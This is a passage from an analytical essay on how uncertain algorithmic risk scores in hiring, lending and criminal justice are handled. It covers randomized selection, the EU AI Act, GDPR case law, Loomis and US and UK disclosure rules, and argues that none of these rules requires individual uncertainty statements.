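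Withholding a prediction makes most sense when it is nearly useless for everyone in an identifiable group. Bernalillo County's violence flag, which was barely better than guessing for Black defendants, may be an example. If a larger study confirmed that result, the county should stop reporting the flag for all defendants rather than hide it case by case. When an individual's probability is merely in doubt, a warning about what is missing, such as "few past borrowers had a file like this one", gives the lender something to investigate.

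### Drawing lots

Sometimes further investigation is impossible or impractical. An employer with 800 applicants and 20 interview slots may be unable to tell the applicants ranked 15th and 25th apart. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that the employer should then draw lots.

Jain and colleagues build on the philosopher John Broome's idea that several people can have a claim to something only one of them can have. Broome thinks fairness requires giving someone with a slightly weaker claim a slightly smaller chance, whereas a ranking gives them none. Jain and colleagues add that many employers buy the same software, so an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected everywhere. That would be less likely if each employer held its own lottery.

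In one version of their proposal, the employer would interview the top 10 applicants and choose the other 10 by lottery from the next 20, with somewhat better odds for those with higher scores. Jain and colleagues tested this version on Swiss data about unemployed people, with places on a support programme for a quarter of them. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, about 63% of those chosen stayed out of work for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points.

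Another version uses disagreement between models. Researchers retrained a model 11 times and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter. Anyone whom only some of the models ranked there entered a lottery, with better odds the more models ranked them there. For one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places, with a loss of just 0.2 points.

One objection to lotteries is that they sometimes pass over a better candidate. Jain and colleagues reply that this loss may be an illusion, because the ranking was uncertain to begin with. The Swiss results suggest the loss is real but very small. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) tested lotteries on reviews of grant proposals and conference papers and found a clear advantage over picking the top candidates. However, its measure assumes the worst case, where the true order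 could be any that the candidates' uncertainty ranges allow.

The philosopher Brad Hooker raised a different objection to Broome. He argued that it would be very unfair if a weighted lottery gave a medicine to someone who would only lose a finger without it, rather than to someone who would die. Restricting the lottery to people near the cut-off largely answers this objection, but it doesn't help someone whom a biased score has placed 400th, because they never enter the draw.

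Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant on his own case, not in comparison with others. Releasing the 21-year-old doesn't take a place from another defendant. The same is true of most loans, since a lender with enough money can approve everyone whose loan should make a profit. Lotteries therefore suit hiring and admissions best. An employer that uses one should fix the size of the band and the odds before seeing the names, and keep a record of the draw. Otherwise, a recruiter could draw again until a preferred candidate won.

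## What the law requires tools to disclose

Employers and courts are free to mark predictions as uncertain, but hardly any law requires it. The main rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom require evidence that a tool works in general, reasons for a refusal, or a human who can overrule the tool. None clearly requires a tool to state how uncertain its prediction about a particular person is.

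### Accuracy figures in the manual

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most AI systems that screen people for jobs, university places or loans as "high-risk", along with many that help police and courts assess offenders. The European Commission's text of Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give users instructions that state how accurate it was in tests, by which measures, and what could change that accuracy. Article 15 requires the accuracy to be "appropriate" but does not define the word.

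A supplier could probably satisfy much of this by printing an AUC of .65 in the manual. The 21-year-old's judge would then know how well the tool ranks defendants in general, but not that 45% of people with his scores were arrested again, or that other good models estimate his chance of rearrest at anywhere from 36% to 52%.

Two phrases in Article 13 might require more disclosure. Under one, providers must disclose, "when appropriate", the system's performance "regarding specific persons or groups of persons". The 2026 paper that recommended individual conflict ratios treats this as covering individuals. A court could agree, but the next words, "on which the system is intended to be used", fit kinds of people, such as older applicants, better than one defendant.

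The other phrase, which requires information that lets users interpret the output, is the better basis for a claim. Users cannot interpret a score of 5 on a six-point scale without knowing how often people who scored 5 were arrested, so a supplier that leaves out that rate has arguably failed to explain its output.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that "appropriate" accuracy should mean doing at least as well as the average human at the same task, or as well as a commonly used non-AI system if that system does better than the human. A supplier whose tool fell short would have to prove that the tool's benefits to society outweighed the risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank, and the project had support or input from companies including Amazon and Microsoft.

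This floor makes sense for tasks whose right answer someone can soon check. For predictions about people, selective labels make even the human's accuracy hard to establish, and it took a randomized trial to measure one judge's mistakes in Dane County. The floor could also be very low. Unstructured interviews correlate only .19 with job performance, so a hiring tool could beat them and still predict performance poorly.

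It is also unclear what should count as accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 released defendants, 30 were later arrested for violence. The tool flagged 12 of those 30 and 87 other people, so it classified 89.5% of defendants correctly. A tool that never flagged anyone would classify 97% correctly. Schnurr recommends that regulators agree on measures for each field. For rare outcomes, they would have to avoid using the percentage of people classified correctly.

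These duties don't yet bind suppliers of screening tools. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready.

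Some tools may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will cover systems already on the market by that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a supplier retrains a hiring tool every year, whether the requirements cover it will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

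### A human in charge and an explanation afterwards

Article 14, on human oversight, requires a supplier to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

Making users aware of over-reliance is a modest goal. A supplier could meet the wording of Article 14 with a training slide, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure whether users still follow wrong predictions. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians who apparently misread withheld predictions had all confirmed beforehand that they knew what the message about a withheld prediction meant.

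Article 86 gives the person scored a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so this right can help an applicant whom a recruiter turned down after looking at a score.

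BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 also doesn't specify whether the "main elements" include the tool's uncertainty. An employer could truthfully explain that a low match score counted heavily against an applicant without mentioning that the score was unstable.

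People could dispute when the right in Article 86 starts, because the article is in Chapter IX of the Act, while the amendment postponed the duties on accuracy and oversight in Chapter III.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already forbids decisions with serious effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In these cases, the person must have safeguards, including the right to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

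In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

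The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation of her score. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

The legal status of a score depends on what people do with it. If recruiters never open applications below the software's top 20, the ranking probably counts as a decision against everyone else, even if recruiters were free to read those applications. A score that users regularly overrule is harder to call a decision. A company that argues its score is not a decision should measure how the score changes what users decide, not just how often they agree with it.

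Under the judgment, a national law that authorises automated decisions must require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and measures to minimise the risk of errors. German law also requires a scientifically recognised method and data that are demonstrably relevant to the prediction. These conditions cover how a bureau produces its scores, but they don't oblige it to report how uncertain any one score is.

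In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect a mistake.

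According to Data Protection Hub's summary of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material in private. The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

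That kind of explanation does address the individual prediction. A borrower might learn that she would have passed with one fewer late payment, and then show that the late payment belonged to someone else. But this explanation assumes that the model is right and only the data might be wrong. Carla, whom the lender turned down at an estimated 12% risk, would learn what pushed her above the cut-off, but not that half of the equally accurate models estimated her risk at 9%.

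Lenders should check the current wording of Article 22, because the Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices apply the ban to predictions of reoffending as well as first offences, including predictions used in pretrial detention decisions.

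The guidelines give the example of a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another example is a tool that rates children as likely future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high rating. A prediction falls outside the ban only if it also rests on something "real, substantial and meaningful", such as verified facts that link the person to a crime.

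If a European version of the Public Safety Assessment counted as AI at all, the EU AI Act would probably treat it as high-risk rather than ban it, because the tool scores the current charge and past convictions as well as age, and the judge also considers the case.

This test does not depend on accuracy. A tool that used only age and address would be illegal even if it were perfectly calibrated, and one that used convictions could be legal even if it were badly calibrated. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the principle that people should answer for what they have done, not for what software predicts. That principle can justify banning even an accurate tool, but judges can't use it to decide how far to trust a legal one.

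A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under them. Other controls had more effect in the Netherlands, where the justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending and was used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that OxRec relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Forum doesn't explain how the investigators counted misjudgements. Among people correctly rated at a 25% risk, about one in four will reoffend, so a reoffence alone doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

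### Wisconsin's five warnings

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, comes closer than most rules to requiring a statement of uncertainty. Eric Loomis argued that a sentence based partly on his COMPAS score was unfair because he couldn't examine the secret formula behind the score. The state's Supreme Court allowed courts to use the tool, provided that, as Sargeant and colleagues put it, the score was not the sole basis for a sentence and judges exercised independent judgment.

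It also prescribed what the five written warnings must cover:

- The vendor keeps secret how the tool calculates its scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population.
- Some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Its developers designed it to help prison and probation staff after sentencing, not to help judges choose a sentence.

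The warning about Wisconsin is the most useful because it gives judges a specific reason to distrust any percentage from the national sample. Once someone does the study, the warning should give the results instead.

The warning about groups is the least useful. It repeats the claim that group data can't support a conclusion about one person, an argument that Mossman, Dawid and others have answered. A judge needs to know how strong the group evidence is, but none of the five warnings has to include a number.

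The court in *Loomis* also accepted that COMPAS could take a defendant's sex into account, because this made the scores more accurate. US federal employment law, by contrast, has forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer therefore can't use Kelley's formula to move applicants' scores towards the average for their own race or sex, even if this would reduce the total error.

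### Reasons for a refused loan

American credit law requires the most specific disclosures to individuals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose her score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers.

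These duties also apply to complex models, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in a 2022 circular. They come from the law itself, so withdrawing any guidance would not remove them.

A notice to Carla might therefore read: "Your score was 640 on a scale from 300 to 850. The main reasons were a short credit history and high card balances." She can learn from this what to work on, but not that her risk of default is 12% or that the lender's cut-off is 11%. The phrase "short credit history" is the only hint that her file contains little evidence. A reader could take it to mean that people with short histories often default, when the problem may be that the lender knows too little about her.

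Regulation B also has a rule about accuracy. A lender may count an applicant's age in a scoring system only if the system is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", which means someone must validate it using accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Even then, the system can't treat old age as a negative factor. The validation covers the system as a whole, so a lender can pass with a model that is well calibrated on average even if its prediction for Carla is very uncertain.

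### Hiring tests in American law

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, require validation only when a test has an adverse impact. The usual sign of adverse impact is that one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. If an employer selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is .70, and the employer should either change the procedure or show that it is related to the job.

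To validate a test with outcome data, an employer correlates its scores with job performance. The Guidelines generally accept a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level, and they set no minimum size. With 1,000 employees, a correlation of about .06 is enough. A test that weak picks the better of two applicants about 52% of the time. The Guidelines warn that enforcers will look closely at a low correlation from a large study if the test has a large adverse impact. But they require no evidence that a test works if it affects all groups equally.

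Federal enforcement has weakened. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed from its website its 2023 guidance on how these rules apply to AI, and that April President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Job seekers can still sue, since Congress wrote the rule against unjustified adverse impact into the statute.

In the leading lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin let most of the new claims proceed in June 2026. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its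 California headquarters.

The judge also allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities by using signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. The ruling doesn't decide who is right, and the case isn't about disclosure. But if the plaintiffs prove unequal effects, the company may have to show that its scores predict something relevant to the job, and a match with a job description may not be enough.

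The plaintiffs in the *Kistler* case against Eightfold argue that a match score is a consumer report, like a credit report. If the courts agree, applicants could see what the company holds about them and dispute errors before an employer acts on that information. They could correct a wrong job title this way, but probably not an unreliable forecast.

State and city rules have been changing quickly and may have been amended after 2025. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to notify applicants and publish a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 57% of men and 43% of women do, the ratio for women is 43/57, or about 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require evidence that the scores predict performance, so a tool that assigned scores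 at random would do very well in the audit.

As written, Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination goes further. A company that uses a high-risk system to make an adverse decision must state the principal reasons and how the system contributed. The person affected can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and the federal government has since moved to challenge state AI laws, naming Colorado's.

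California has two sets of rules. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, and they make anti-bias testing relevant when someone sues. Its privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions about jobs, education and loans, among other things. People can ask how such a tool processed their information to produce its output. They can often opt out, but an employer can refuse if it uses the tool only to assess ability and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Regulators could make this exception more demanding by asking for evidence that the tool works.

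### Britain

British law used to follow the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets companies make such decisions unless they use specially protected data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Companies must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest it.

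These safeguards do not apply if a human had "meaningful" involvement, a term that ministers can define. This gives lenders a reason to add a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends. If the officer's involvement counts as meaningful, the applicant also loses her right to information about the logic of the decision. Sargeant and colleagues want decision-makers to give written reasons, which would at least leave evidence of whether the officer had thought about the case.

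The Equality Act 2010 applies whether or not a person reviews the tool's output, and it can cover how uncertain predictions are handled. Suppose a lender withholds predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and this sends 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants to slow manual review. Although the threshold is the same for everyone, a Black applicant could claim indirect discrimination because it puts her group at a disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrongful refusals.

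This would be hard if manual review doesn't produce fewer mistakes, or if recalibrating the model or adding a warning would work as well. Sargeant and colleagues think the claim is even stronger when the extra uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the lender could have fixed. They also list different thresholds for different groups as a possible alternative. That looks risky, because a threshold that depends on an applicant's race may itself be direct discrimination, which the Act rarely allows anyone to justify.

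Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before and while they use a tool. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the finding did not depend on proof that it was. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body that buys a prediction tool without asking the supplier about calibration within groups is unlikely to meet the duty. This is their interpretation rather than a court ruling, but the duty is the closest British law comes to requiring evidence of calibration. Private lenders and employers have no equivalent duty.

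### What test publishers already report

Professional standards ask for more about uncertainty than these laws do. Three American bodies of educational researchers and psychologists publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition asks test developers to report the standard error of measurement, which shows how much a person's score would typically vary if she could take equivalent tests many times:

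standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the test's reliability is .70, the standard error is 5.5 points. An applicant who scored 80 might easily have got 75 or 85 on another day. An employer with a cut-off of 78 should know this. The *Standards* call for standard errors, especially near each cut-off. They also call for developers to estimate what share of people would get the same classification if they repeated the procedure. This is similar to the self-consistency that Cooper and colleagues measured for algorithms.

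Test publishers have worked this way for decades, which suggests that such figures are practical. The *Standards* aren't law, though courts and regulators consult them. A supplier that describes its product as matching software can also say that it isn't selling a test.

The standard error of measurement also describes only uncertainty about the score, while an employer probably wants to know how uncertain the person's future performance is. A perfectly reliable interview would have a standard error of zero, but with a validity of .42 it would still leave job performance almost as uncertain as before. A supplier that printed "80, plus or minus 0" would describe the score accurately but give a very misleading impression of the applicant's future.

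### The missing statement

| Rule | Evidence of accuracy | Statement of uncertainty | Reasons to the person | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the tool | The tool's general limits | Yes, on request | Yes |
| GDPR | A sound statistical method | No | Yes, on request | Usually on request |
| *Loomis* | No | General warnings | No | Yes |
| US credit law | For systems that use age | No | Yes | No |
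| Uniform Guidelines | After an adverse impact | No | No | No |
| New York City | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No fixed standard | No | Yes | On appeal, where feasible |
| California's privacy rules | For one exception in hiring and education | No | Yes, on request | As one alternative to opting out |
| UK data and equality law | Public bodies must look into bias | No | Yes, if fully automated | On request, if fully automated |
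| Testing standards | Yes | For scores, not outcomes | Not their purpose | Not their purpose |

None of these rules expressly requires a tool to report the outcome rate among people with the same score, the margin of error on that rate, or how much predictions for the person vary among equally good models. The model report for the 21-year-old includes all three, but a court could omit them all without clearly breaking any rule in the table.

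One argument for requiring such a statement is that people can't use a prediction's uncertainty to contest a decision if they don't know about it. Carla can correct a wrong address, but unless someone tells her that the lender's models disagree about her, she can't give that as a reason to look at her rent payments. Competition also discourages voluntary disclosure. If one supplier reports "45%, with other models between 36% and 52%" and its rival reports "5: high risk", a hurried buyer may prefer the rival. A rule that bound both would remove that advantage. The cost should be modest for a supplier that already has outcome data, since it can retrain its model many times before anyone uses it.

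Nobody has shown that such statements improve decisions. Court professionals who saw a range of 30 to 50% made the same release decisions as those who saw a single figure. Judges may read the warnings in *Loomis* once and then skip them, and the same could happen to a standard paragraph on every report. This is a good argument against requiring long text on the first page. It is a weaker argument against giving the information to defence lawyers and rejected applicants, who have a reason to use it and weren't tested in those experiments.

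A mandatory range could also hurt the people it describes. If recruiters avoid candidates whose predictions look uncertain, and those candidates disproportionately belong to one ethnic group, the disclosure could lead to the kind of discrimination claim Sargeant and colleagues describe. Legislators would have to weigh this against the harm some of these people already suffer when a confident low score hides the same uncertainty.

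The most serious practical objection is that a rule that only required suppliers to disclose uncertainty would reward them for comparing nearly identical models. Regulators would have to specify how suppliers must compare models, perhaps separately for hiring, credit and justice. The delay to the EU's technical standards suggests that this could take years.

Many employers also have no outcome data to calculate a rate from. A firm that hires ten people a year can't calibrate a score, so a rule that demanded a percentage would push it to invent one or borrow one from a different workplace. The rule would have to accept "nobody has checked how well this score predicts performance here" as an answer. That disclosure is easy to make, and a supplier that objected to it would have to explain why its customers shouldn't know.
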